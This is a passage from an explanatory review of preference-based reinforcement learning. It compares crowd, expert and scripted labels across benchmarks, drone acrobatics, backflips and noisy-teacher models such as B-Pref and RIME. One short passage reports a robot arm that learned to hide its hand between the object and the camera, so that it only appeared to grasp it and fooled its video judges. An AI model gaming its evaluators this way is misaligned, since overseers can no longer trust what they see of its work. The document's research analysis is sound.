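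Researchers could instead change the scripted teacher. If they know the task reward and can calculate the optimal policy, the script can compare the clips' regret, as it did in the tests on random maps. In the four control groups for which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report both figures, the regret rule matched 56% to 73% of people's answers, compared with 49% to 60% for the partial-return rule. A regret-based script would therefore have matched these people more closely without changing how they answered.

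## Crowdsourced and scripted labels across many benchmark tasks

The delivery-van experiments covered one small game, and Kim and colleagues labelled their offline datasets themselves. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) instead paid a crowd to label 29 benchmark tasks, and trained the same learners on crowd labels and on scripted ones. Whether crowd or scripted labels produced better policies depended largely on the algorithm used to train them.

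### 2,000 labels per task from people new to robotics

About 100 workers aged 18 to 45, from many professions, supplied the labels. None had experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. The tasks were six ant mazes, five Atari games, three driving scenarios, nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, and six datasets of a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

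The appendix lists 2,000 comparisons per task, or 58,000 in total, whereas Kim and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 per dataset. The paper doesn't describe any voting, so each label appears to be one worker's answer rather than a majority of 50, as in the Apple study. Clips lasted two to four seconds. At five seconds per answer, the slower end of the 2017 contractors' pace, one person would need 2.8 hours to label each task and 81 hours to label them all.

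The team took three steps to improve the labels. Workers first read a task description with rules for judging. For the two-legged walker, they were told to prefer a clip with normal walking over one with a near-fall or an abnormal gait, even if the robot covered more ground in the second clip. Workers then studied five example answers that the researchers had analyzed in detail. Finally, the team mixed in some queries that experts had already answered and discarded labels from workers who got too many of them wrong.

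To measure the effect, experts labelled 300 segments from a task in which a car turns left at a junction. Five groups of crowdsourced answers, each covering 100 segments, were compared with the expert labels under three conditions: the description alone, the description with examples, and both with the filter. Accuracy rose with each addition and reached 98% with all three.

Agreement is easier to reach on the left turn because its instructions are almost precise enough to program. A car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, and a car that stays safe beats one that crashes or leaves the road. Otherwise the faster car wins, and workers may call a tie if the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. The phrase "walking abnormally" leaves more room for opinion. Some of the agreement also comes from the filter, which removes workers who disagree with the experts.

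A short check can remove most careless workers. Suppose each worker answers 20 check queries and needs at least 16 right to pass. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, while someone who is right 60% of the time has a 5% chance. But a worker who is right 80% of the time would fail more than a third of the time. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many labels they discarded, so the cost of a usable label is unknown. Knox and colleagues excluded 93 of 143 people in the delivery game.

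### One set of labels, three learners

The team trained policies with IQL, CQL and TD3BC. TD3BC is also an offline algorithm, and it trains the policy to choose actions with a high estimated value while penalising departures from the recorded ones. For each algorithm, the team fitted both a per-step reward model and a transformer like Kim and colleagues'. The table shows averages over the nine walking, hopping and running datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

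| Learner | Reward model | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | Task reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IQL | Per-step | 73.7 | 73.29 | 81.63 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.09 | 81.63 |
| CQL | Per-step | 50.9 | 50.14 | 78.28 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.09 | 55.65 | 78.28 |
| TD3BC | Per-step | 74.8 | 51.86 | 76.45 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.33 | 71.76 | 76.45 |

With IQL, the source of the labels seems to make little difference overall. For the per-step model, the results are close partly because differences between datasets cancel out. Scripted labels did better on seven of the nine datasets, by 13 points on one of them, while crowd labels did 17 points better on Hopper medium-replay.

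With TD3BC and the per-step model, scripted labels did better on all nine datasets. With the transformer, crowdsourced labels did better overall, but almost all of the difference came from two datasets. On the other seven, the two kinds of label differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Poor labels alone can't explain this pattern, because every crowd result for a task comes from the same 2,000 answers. The team trained the reward models separately from the policies, so the same per-step models probably produced both the 73.29 with IQL and the 51.86 with TD3BC. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that errors in the learned rewards could do more damage with TD3BC. IQL estimates values only from recorded actions, whereas TD3BC can also push the policy towards unrecorded actions with high estimated values.

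The mazes and hand tasks show a similar split. Across the three groups of robot tasks, scripted labels had the higher average in all six comparisons with IQL. Crowd labels had the higher average in all six comparisons that paired the transformer with CQL or TD3BC, though sometimes by less than a point. An and colleagues had also found that CQL with a transformer did worse on scripted labels than on human ones. A study that tested only one learner could therefore have favored either kind of label, depending on the learner.

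### Comparisons that can't separate the labels

Each average covers only three runs per dataset, so a single failed run can decide a comparison. With IQL and the per-step model, crowd labels scored 4.1 points lower than scripted ones on the hand tasks. Nearly all of that gap comes from one hammering dataset, where the crowd-label score of 91.22, with a standard deviation of 62.33, is consistent with two runs near 127 and one near 19.

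TD3BC failed in the four larger mazes regardless of the labels, scoring below 4 with every reward, including the task reward. On Hopper medium-replay, CQL scored 95 with the task reward, 53 with crowd labels and the transformer reward model, and about 2 with the other three combinations of labels and reward model. The score of 53 doesn't establish a general advantage for crowd labels, because one of the combinations that scored about 2 used the same crowd labels with the per-step reward model.

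At the other extreme, the recorded behaviour can be so good that the reward hardly matters. On the expert door-opening dataset, IQL scored between 105 and 107 with every reward. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, check for this by also training a policy with every reward set to zero. If that policy does as well as the others, the dataset can't show which reward is better. Yuan and colleagues left expert data out of their Atari tests because learning from it only requires imitation, but they kept it for the hand tasks. They did not train a zero-reward policy.

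Four of the nine published task-reward scores for TD3BC exactly match scores from IQL experiments, including the standard deviations, so the 76.45 in the table above may be wrong. The appendix lists no crowd labels for the three expert hand datasets, although the paper reports crowd results for them.

### The transformer loses its lead

Eight of the datasets also appear in Kim and colleagues' study, which used IQL and far fewer labels. Averaging the scores over those datasets gives a different ranking of the reward models.

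| Datasets | Reward model | 2023 expert labels | 2023 scripted labels | 2024 crowd labels | 2024 scripted labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four mazes | Per-step | 20.2 | 26.3 | 51.7 | 57.5 |
| Four mazes | Transformer | 49.4 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| Four Hopper and Walker2d | Per-step | 62.4 | 79.6 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| Four Hopper and Walker2d | Transformer | 83.7 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 85.8 |

In the mazes, the transformer's 29-point lead with human labels disappeared. On the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the transformer went from leading to trailing by 15 points, mainly because of Hopper medium-replay. There the per-step model scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.65, almost the reverse of the 11.56 and 84.54 in the earlier study.

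Yuan and colleagues still call the transformer more stable and suggest that it captures key events as people do. Their crowd results with CQL and TD3BC support choosing it, but those with IQL don't. The larger number of labels and an implementation with three networks may both have helped the per-step model. Hejna and Sadigh had already shown how much tuning could improve that model with only the original labels. Having human labels is therefore little reason for a small team to choose the transformer.

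### Breakout and the left turn

For Atari, the team used a reward model designed for images and a version of CQL for games with a fixed set of moves. They advised workers to watch a video of each game and play it for at least ten minutes.

| Game | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | Game's own reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boxing | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 78.2 ± 7.8 |
| Breakout | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 | 79.9 ± 42.0 |
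| Enduro | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 | 196.9 ± 4.9 |
| Pong | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| Qbert | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 | 11,013 ± 1,656 |

Agents trained on crowd labels had the higher average in all five games, but the differences in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are much smaller than the spread between runs. The difference in Qbert is larger, about 2.3 standard errors, but is still uncertain with only three runs per condition. Only Breakout shows a clear difference, and there the crowd-labelled agent still earned less than half as much as one trained on the game's own reward.

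A Breakout clip lasts two seconds, and in many clips the ball may not hit a brick. A script that counts points can't rank two clips without a hit, but a person can see whether the paddle is about to miss the ball. This could explain the crowd's advantage, although in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments the same attention to the ball made human labels do worse than scripted ones. An agent that learns from fixed recordings may have less opportunity to exploit such a preference, since it can't try new behaviour and train on the results.

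In the driving tasks, IQL policies reached the destination in 71% of attempts with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with the task reward. Most of the difference between crowd and scripted labels came from the left turn, where the success rates were 70% with crowd labels and 52% with scripted labels. On the straight road, the rates were 62% and 55% in ordinary traffic, and 80% and 81% in aggressive traffic.

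### Do people take a broader view?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted labels are short-sighted, whereas people can judge flexibly and consider the whole task. The driving reward shows how this could happen. It adds the distance travelled at each step and subtracts 40 for a collision. Suppose the distance is in metres and a clip covers five seconds of driving. A car that travels 50 metres and then crashes scores 10 on these two terms, while a car that waits for traffic and moves 5 metres scores 5. If the other terms are equal, the scripted teacher labels the clip with the crash as better.

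The workers would have chosen the waiting car because the researchers had told them to put safety and reaching the destination ahead of speed. The researchers then scored the policies by how often they reached the destination. As in the ant mazes, a script could have followed the same rules, so the improvement may come more from better criteria than from human judgement.

The filter makes the explanation harder to support because it removed people whose answers differed from the experts', and with them much of the variety a crowd might add. The reward models also correlated strongly with the task reward on the four walking and running tasks the team examined, so the workers' standard there can't have been very different from that reward. If the workers' broader view had produced generally better labels, IQL should have benefited on the robot tasks as well.

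The paper also describes the crowd-trained driver as more cautious than the one trained on the task reward. In its example, the crowd-trained car waits at a junction where the reward-trained car hits the car in front. On average, though, the crowd-trained cars were only about 2% slower, and slightly faster on the left turn.

A separate experiment, which had no scripted counterpart, gives better evidence that crowdworkers could convey something hard to program. They compared 4,000 pairs of clips of a simulated walker on five qualities, including how human it looked. The team then set the trained policy to three levels of "humanness" and showed the results to five evaluators who didn't know the settings. All five identified the most human-like walk, and four identified the least human-like one.

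### Choosing which pairs the crowd should label

In active query selection, software picks the pairs that should be most informative. Two tests of it with crowd labels led to different conclusions. Yuan and colleagues collected 100 new labels with each selection method and trained IQL policies with the per-step model. To select by disagreement, they started with 20 random pairs, then twice added the 40 pairs on which several reward models differed most.

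On Hopper medium-replay, this method scored 63.28, compared with 42.75 for random selection and 44.53 for choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. The same learner scored 87.1 with the 2,000 labels of the main experiment. The test also covered a maze, but two of the three maze scores exactly match results from the main experiments, so they may be copying errors. That leaves one dataset, with three runs and one set of labels per method.

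Zhou and Biyik tested selection on the crowd labels from *Uni-RLHF*. Their method keeps a range of plausible reward models and updates it after each answer. It then picks the query with the highest expected information gain,

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H\big(\text{average prediction}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{each model's prediction}\big),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. If three models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the average is 50%, with an uncertainty of 1 bit. The three predictions have an average uncertainty of 0.65 bits, so the gain is 0.35 bits. As with selection by disagreement, a pair scores zero if all three models predict 50%.

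With scripted labels that included some deliberate errors, selection by information gain clearly beat random selection for three of the five tested ways of representing uncertainty. One of the three was the common method of training several networks. With crowd labels, it did not beat random selection for any of the five, and none of the resulting models predicted the crowd's answers well.

They suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. Ordinary mistakes could have had a similar effect. The software also had fewer queries to choose from, because it could pick only pairs that the crowd had already labelled, whereas the scripted tests offered 150,000 pairs per task.

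The measure also limits how well the reward models could score. Zhou and Biyik averaged the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to held-out answers. A model that gives both possible answers equal probability scores −0.69. If 20% of the held-out answers are wrong, even a model that knows the correct preferences and the error rate can't score above −0.50 on average. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward is poor, and the study reports no policies trained on crowd labels. With scripted labels, reward models with clearly different scores led to policies of similar quality.

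Together, the two tests don't justify much effort on active selection for a small crowd-labelled dataset. Active selection also makes workers wait while the software retrains its models between rounds.

### Giving reliable workers more weight

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that keep every worker's labels but trust some workers more, whereas a filter either keeps or discards all of a worker's labels. The best-known method, the Dawid-Skene model from the 1970s, estimates how often each worker gives each answer when a particular answer is correct, and uses these rates to infer the correct labels.

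In the simplest case, there are two equally likely answers and each worker is right with probability $p$ whichever is correct. The best vote then gives that worker a weight of

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41. A single 90% worker therefore outweighs five 60% workers who all disagree with them.

The model, like the weighted vote that Chhan and colleagues tested, infers reliability from several workers' answers to the same queries and assumes independent errors. The main *Uni-RLHF* datasets don't seem to contain such overlapping answers, which require extra judgements. For a small team, check queries require fewer. If ten workers share 2,000 queries and each answers the same 20 checks, the checks add 200 answers, or 10%, whereas having a second person answer every query would add 100%.

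Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate reliability while the agent trains. Their trainers mark single actions as right or wrong, and the agent combines this feedback with an ordinary task reward. If a trainer is right with probability $C$ and has approved an action $\Delta$ more times than they have rejected it, their feedback multiplies the action's weight by

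$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta}.$$

Two approvals of an action multiply its weight by 81 if the trainer is right 90% of the time, by 2.25 if the trainer is right 60% of the time, and by 0.18 if the trainer is right only 30% of the time. In the last case, the agent becomes less likely to choose the action.

In a small game based on Pac-Man, agents that assumed their trainers were 80% reliable learned poorly when the true figure was lower. Agents that estimated the trainers' reliability did well at every level tested, from 20% to 80%, although at 80% the agents that assumed the correct figure did best because they had nothing to estimate. All the trainers were simulated with fixed error rates, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with a real crowd.

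These methods also assume there is one correct answer, which Ibrahim and colleagues note isn't always true when labels are subjective. If most workers prefer a fast gait and one consistently prefers a calm one, the methods will count that worker's taste as error and give their answers less weight.

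## Acrobatic drone flight and other tasks with no adequate reward function

Human labels are most useful where nobody can write an adequate reward function, but such tasks also lack a reliable score for comparing policies. *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated drone to fly continuous vertical loops, called powerloops, from 1,000 labels. The labels came from a script in one condition and from a single human annotator in the other. The policies then flew a real 220-gram drone.

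### A hand-written reward for loops

The script needed a reward function, so the team wrote one. Leaving out the small penalties for jittery commands, it is

$$r = 0.5\,v - 3\,d,$$

where $v$ is the drone's speed along the target circle, up to a maximum, and $d$ is its distance from the plane of the loop. If the units are metres and seconds, flying at 6 metres per second earns 3 points per step, and drifting one metre out of the plane cancels them.

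A person watching the loop from the side can see the drone's speed but can't easily see it drift towards or away from the camera, and may not see jittery commands either. The formula also has no term for the size of the loop, which a viewer would notice at once.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

The team's starting point was Preference PPO, a version of the 2017 method that trains the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In their extension, the reward model predicts two numbers for each step: a mean reward $m_t$ and a standard deviation $s_t$, which expresses how uncertain the reward is. For a whole segment, the means add up, and the spreads combine as they do for independent random errors:

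$$m(\sigma) = \sum_t m_t, \qquad s(\sigma) = \sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2}.$$

The probability that the annotator prefers segment 1 is then

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \Phi\left(\frac{m(\sigma^1) - m(\sigma^2)}{\sqrt{s(\sigma^1)^2 + s(\sigma^2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

For two segments with mean totals of 3 and 2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 0.731 regardless of their spreads. The new formula predicts 0.76 when each segment has a spread of 1, and 0.59 when each has a spread of 3. The model can therefore account for contradictory answers about confusing clips by widening the spreads without moving the means.

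Doubling every mean and every spread leaves the probability unchanged, so the labels can't determine the scale of the reward. Merk and colleagues added a loss term to stabilise the spreads. It pulls the average spread towards a fixed target, which also sets the scale.

Five networks make these predictions separately. The policy trains on their average plus a random bonus that grows with their disagreement. If the networks predict 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 for a step, the average is 1 and the bonus adds 0.56 on average. If they all predict 1, there is no bonus. The bonus encourages the drone to try manoeuvres that the labels don't yet cover. Before each retraining, the software tests the networks on the newest labels and restarts the worst one from scratch.

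### The 88.4% comes from scripted labels

The team tested each addition with 1,000 scripted labels, on the drone and on the simulated two-legged walker that Metcalf and colleagues used. The table gives the best average score during training, with the standard deviation over three runs. Each row from the third onwards adds one component to the row above it.

| Method | Drone loops | Walker |
|---|---:|---:|
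| PPO with the hand-written reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |
| Preference PPO | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| With means and spreads | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| With the disagreement bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| With restarts (the full method) | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |

On the drone, the full method reached 88.4% of the score achieved with the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. These figures measure how well each method recovers a known reward from scripted preferences. Neither figure involves human labels, although the study's abstract reports both alongside its claims about human preferences.

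The gap between the two methods is only about 1.4 standard errors. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't show statistical significance across all conditions, because agents often failed to get past the first half-flip. It is also unclear which component helped, since the bonus lowered the drone's score and raised the walker's, while the restarts did the opposite.

The scores also benefit from the hand-written reward, which the team used to find the best point in training. Someone teaching a new manoeuvre would have no such reward function.

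### One annotator, 1,064 comparisons

In the human-label condition, the team changed only the source of the labels. The annotator compared pairs of 1.25-second animations and answered "I can't tell" 64 times. The software replaced those pairs, so reaching 1,000 labels took 1,064 comparisons. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or 16 seconds per comparison, so the labelling alone must have been faster.

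Merk and colleagues report no numerical score for the resulting policy. The annotator chose which saved version to evaluate and fly. They describe the policy as successful and show image sequences of its loops in simulation and on the real drone. The team also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from 1,000 human labels, using the same method and settings. They had no hand-written reward for this manoeuvre, so there was no scripted condition.

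These results show that one person can teach a drone acrobatics with 1,000 preference labels. They don't show whether human labels worked better or worse than scripted ones, or how many of each kind are needed for the same performance. The real flights don't answer these questions either, because the team also flew policies trained on scripted labels. The simulation images show only each method's best flight, so they are weak evidence of how reliably its policies can loop.

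The same person supplied the labels and picked the final version. This is a reasonable test if the goal is to satisfy that person, but it doesn't show whether they would have liked a policy trained on scripted preferences just as much.

### How often the annotator and the formula agreed

The annotator preferred the clip with the higher hand-written reward in 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties. One passage in the paper describes this as agreement with "the reward model", which could mean the learned one, but the abstract and discussion make clear that it means the hand-written reward.

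Random answers would agree with the formula half the time, so 60.7% is closer to chance than to full agreement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that makes this easier to see, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ counts the pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ those on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ those that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, the drone figures give 0.607 − 0.393 = 0.21. If the annotator had called a fifth of the pairs ties, the coefficient would be 0.19.

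Merk and colleagues conclude that it is hard to capture what people want in a hand-written reward. They may be right, but mistakes by the annotator would also lower the agreement. The clips are short, and the team notes that the camera angle can make a manoeuvre look better or worse. The software also picked a third to a half of the pairs (the paper is inconsistent) because the networks disagreed about them, and such pairs may be harder to judge than random ones.

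Asking the annotator the same questions twice would help distinguish a different preference from mistakes. If the annotator wanted exactly what the formula rewards but answered wrongly at random 39.3% of the time, two answers to the same query would match only 52% of the time ($0.607^2 + 0.393^2$). An annotator who consistently preferred a different kind of loop would repeat nearly every answer. Even at 16 seconds each, 100 repeated queries would take less than half an hour.

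The policy's success is some evidence against pure error. The learning-theory estimate used earlier for crowd labels implies that 1,000 labels with a random error rate of 39.3% are about as informative as 46 perfect ones. That seems few for a manoeuvre on which many scripted runs failed with 1,000 error-free labels.

Whatever the cause, the low agreement makes the hand-written reward a poor measure of the human-trained policy. But the 60.7% figure doesn't show which finished policy people would prefer, since a reward can score many short clips wrongly and still train a policy that flies a good loop.

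*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether the alignment coefficient predicts which trained agents will be preferred in a racing game. Drawing on a full set of 400 preferences, the study found that the coefficient was reliable only above a certain number of preferences. The main experiments collected at most 40, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help.

### Backflips with 900, 50 and 300 labels

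The best-known behaviour taught without a benchmark reward is the backflip of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to flip, land upright and repeat. They used 900 of their own labels and took less than an hour, or under four seconds per label.

A reward for this behaviour does exist, although it isn't a very good one. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title as Rahtz's code, *learning from human preferences*, the researchers report spending two hours on a hand-written alternative. In simplified notation, it is

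$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05u),$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is height, $p$ is roughly the power of the joints and $u$ is the speed of backward travel. The robot did learn to flip with this reward, but the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant". The formula mainly rewards spinning fast and has no term for a clean landing.

*PEBBLE* (2021) needed only 50 labels for a single backflip, again from the researchers themselves. Its agent first explores without a task, so the early clips show more varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, the software recalculates the rewards for all past experience, so the policy can keep learning from old data.

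Kim and colleagues used the same training scheme in 2023 to teach Hopper a double backflip, with two rotations in each jump. They gave 300 labels in three rounds of 100, one round every 10,000 steps. Hopper learned the double backflip with their transformer reward model but not with the per-step model. They explain that the reward has to reflect how many rotations the robot has already made, which may be impossible to infer from the current step alone. This result supports using a reward model with memory more clearly than their benchmark results do, which better tuning partly overturned.

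The drop from 900 labels to 300 doesn't mean that labels became three times as effective, because the double backflip is harder, the training algorithm had changed, and *PEBBLE* had already managed the single flip with 50 labels. None of the three studies looked for the minimum number of labels needed or reported how many attempts failed. They also have no comparison with scripted preferences and no score, so the evidence of success is video.

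Someone could still run the missing comparison for the single backflip by using OpenAI's formula as a scripted teacher. But scoring the results by the same formula would favour the scripted labels and reward fast spinning over a graceful flip.

### When the top score goes to the wrong gait

A benchmark reward can also be inadequate for an ordinary task. In *PEBBLE*, a walker trained on the benchmark's reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. The researchers used 200 human labels to train it to walk on both. The benchmark score could not have ranked the two-legged gait higher, because the one-legged gait already had the maximum.

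Judging by video avoids this problem but introduces others. OpenAI's announcement describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. If they had evaluated the finished policy from the original camera position, the video would have misled the judges as it had the labellers.

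### Comparing finished policies blind

In a blind comparison, judges watch two finished policies without knowing how the researchers trained them and choose the better one. This would compare human-trained and script-trained drones on a common scale that doesn't depend on the script's reward, and prevent judges from favouring the policy they had taught.

Kim and colleagues' blind test of their ant-maze policies is a useful model for testing drone policies. It covered 40 trials, and the judges skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. This makes the choices more meaningful but hides how often both methods fail. Many drone runs never got past a half-flip, so a drone test should report those failures separately.

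Forty trials are enough to detect a strong preference. If judges had no real preference, one policy or the other would win 27 or more trials only about 4% of the time. But more trials can't make up for too few training runs, so a fair test would need several policies trained on each kind of label, filmed from angles the annotator hadn't used.

The choice of judges also matters, because the original annotator can say whether the policy matches their own taste, while people who gave no labels can say whether others share it. If only the annotator preferred the drone trained on human labels, those labels would have conveyed a personal style, but if the others preferred it too, the hand-written reward would probably be missing something that most viewers care about.

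## Scripted teachers that make mistakes

The drone annotator's choices matched the hand-written reward on 60.7% of pairs, whereas an ordinary scripted teacher matches its reward on every pair. Lee and colleagues built the *B-Pref* benchmark partly to make scripted teachers less perfect. It adds human-like faults to the script, so researchers can test, without recruiting anyone, how bad answers affect a learner.

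### Five faults and one pair of clips

In *B-Pref*, the probability that the teacher prefers clip A to clip B follows an extended Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^B\right)}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the number of steps in a clip. $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the teacher approaches the error-free script. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by giving more weight to the end of the clip.

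The program also discards a query if both clips' totals are below a skip threshold, and declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a tie threshold. Otherwise it samples a choice using the formula, then reverses it with probability $\epsilon$.

Suppose each clip lasts 50 steps. In clip A, a walker earns 0.12 per step for 25 steps, then falls and earns nothing. In clip B, it lies on the ground for 25 steps, then gets up and earns 0.08 per step. The totals are 3 and 2. Lee and colleagues switch on one fault at a time, with these results for the example:

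| Teacher | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | $\beta \to \infty$ | Always A |
| Random choice | $\beta = 1$ | A 73.1% of the time |
| Flipped labels | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A 90% of the time |
| Ties | Threshold rises with the policy's return | A at first, a tie once the return passes 200 |
| Skipped queries | Threshold rises with the policy's return | A at first, no answer once the return passes 600 |
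| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Always B |

The short-sighted teacher picks B because the last ten steps carry about two thirds of the total weight. A's weighted total is 0.08, against 0.74 for B. The tie and skip thresholds equal a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of that length. With the 1,000-step episodes assumed in the table, a policy return of 400 gives a threshold of 2.

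Random choice and flipped labels produce different mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, but less than once in 20,000 answers when they differ by 10. A teacher with flipped labels is wrong 10% of the time in both cases.

### Which faults hurt

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE, which explores before it receives any labels, and Preference PPO, their updated version of the 2017 method. They used two walking tasks, Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. PEBBLE received 500 to 2,000 labels on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks.

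PEBBLE and Preference PPO both did fairly well with the error-free, tie and skip teachers, but often did poorly with random choice or flipped labels. PEBBLE beat Preference PPO in most environments. On Quadruped, the tie and skip teachers gave better results than the error-free teacher.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with five runs per teacher. The table shows PEBBLE's average return on the walking tasks and its success rate on Hammer, an arm task.

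| Task | Error-free | Ties | Skipped queries | Short-sighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

Ties helped on all three tasks, though the gain on Quadruped was only about 1.2 standard errors. These results make it somewhat more plausible that ties explain the crowd's early advantage in the Apple study.

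Lee and colleagues also tried to protect PEBBLE from flipped labels by softening each label from $(1,0)$ to $(0.95, 0.05)$, but this barely helped. They cite the 2017 experiments as precedent, but Christiano and colleagues had softened the reward model's prediction instead of the label. The two changes have different effects when the teacher makes an obvious mistake. If the reward model puts one clip five points ahead and the teacher picks the other, the slope of the loss is 0.94 with the softened label and 0.11 with the softened prediction. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether the 2017 adjustment works.

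### The price of a random error

If a scripted teacher flips each label with probability $e$, training needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, the same factor used earlier for crowd labels. For example, if 10 of 100 labels are flipped, 90 pull the reward model in the right direction and 10 in the wrong one, so the net pull is 80 instead of 100. The random scatter in that pull stays about the same. Because the pull grows in proportion to the number of labels and the scatter only with its square root, making up for the lost fifth takes $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6, times as many labels.

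A flip rate of 25% multiplies the number of labels needed by 4, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by 25. A task that needs 500 perfect labels would need about 780 at a flip rate of 10%, 2,000 at 25% and 12,500 at 40%. By the same calculation, the 2017 efficiency ratios of 0.5 and 0.6 correspond to flip rates of about 15% and 11%, slightly above the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed.

This is an approximation, and it assumes that errors don't depend on the query. Cheng and colleagues' results allow a check of the formula, though they didn't set out to test it. By the formula, $N$ labels with 20% errors carry as much information as $0.36N$ perfect labels, and $2N$ labels with 30% errors carry as much as $0.32N$, so the two should lead to similar policies. So should $N$ labels with 10% errors ($0.64N$) and $2N$ with 20% ($0.72N$). In the table, $N$ is 500 for Walker, 2,000 for Quadruped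 and 10,000 for Button Press. RIME is the learner that Cheng and colleagues designed to withstand errors.

| Task and learner | $N$ labels, 20% errors | $2N$ labels, 30% errors | $N$ labels, 10% errors | $2N$ labels, 20% errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, PEBBLE | 490 | 431 | 749 | 656 |
| Walker, RIME | 806 | 741 | 909 | 894 |
| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 171 | 165 | 292 | 212 |
| Quadruped, RIME | 400 | 301 | 484 | 477 |
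| Button Press, PEBBLE | 21.6% | 22.0% | 93.1% | 26.2% |
| Button Press, RIME | 92.2% | 80.0% | 99.9% | 93.4% |

Most pairs of scores are fairly close, but the larger, noisier set of labels did worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and PEBBLE did far worse with it on Button Press. So the formula seems to overestimate the value of noisy labels, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot.

Estimating how many perfect labels a noisy set is worth fails more clearly at high error rates. By this estimate, 10,000 labels with 40% errors should be worth 400 perfect ones, and 1,000 labels with 30% errors should be worth 160. But on Walker, RIME scored 555 with the larger set and 741 with the smaller one, so past a certain error rate a team can't rely on more labels to make up for the errors.

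### How RIME filters suspicious labels

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. Neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions, so a label that the reward model fits badly is more likely to be wrong. At each update, the software calculates the loss of every label and uses only those below a threshold,

$$\tau = -\ln \rho + 0.5\rho + w_t s,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update and $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The weight $w_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. This makes the filter lenient at first, when a large loss may only mean that the policy is showing new behaviour.

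The first two terms come from a theorem. If every correct label has a loss of at most 0.3, the reward model gives each correct label a probability of at least 74%. A flipped label then has a probability of at most 26% and a loss of at least 1.35, so a threshold between 0.3 and 1.35 would separate all the correct labels from the flipped ones.

The update skips labels whose loss is above the threshold, unless the loss exceeds 6.9, which means that the reward model gave the labeled answer a probability below one in a thousand. In that case, the software reverses the label and trains on the opposite answer.

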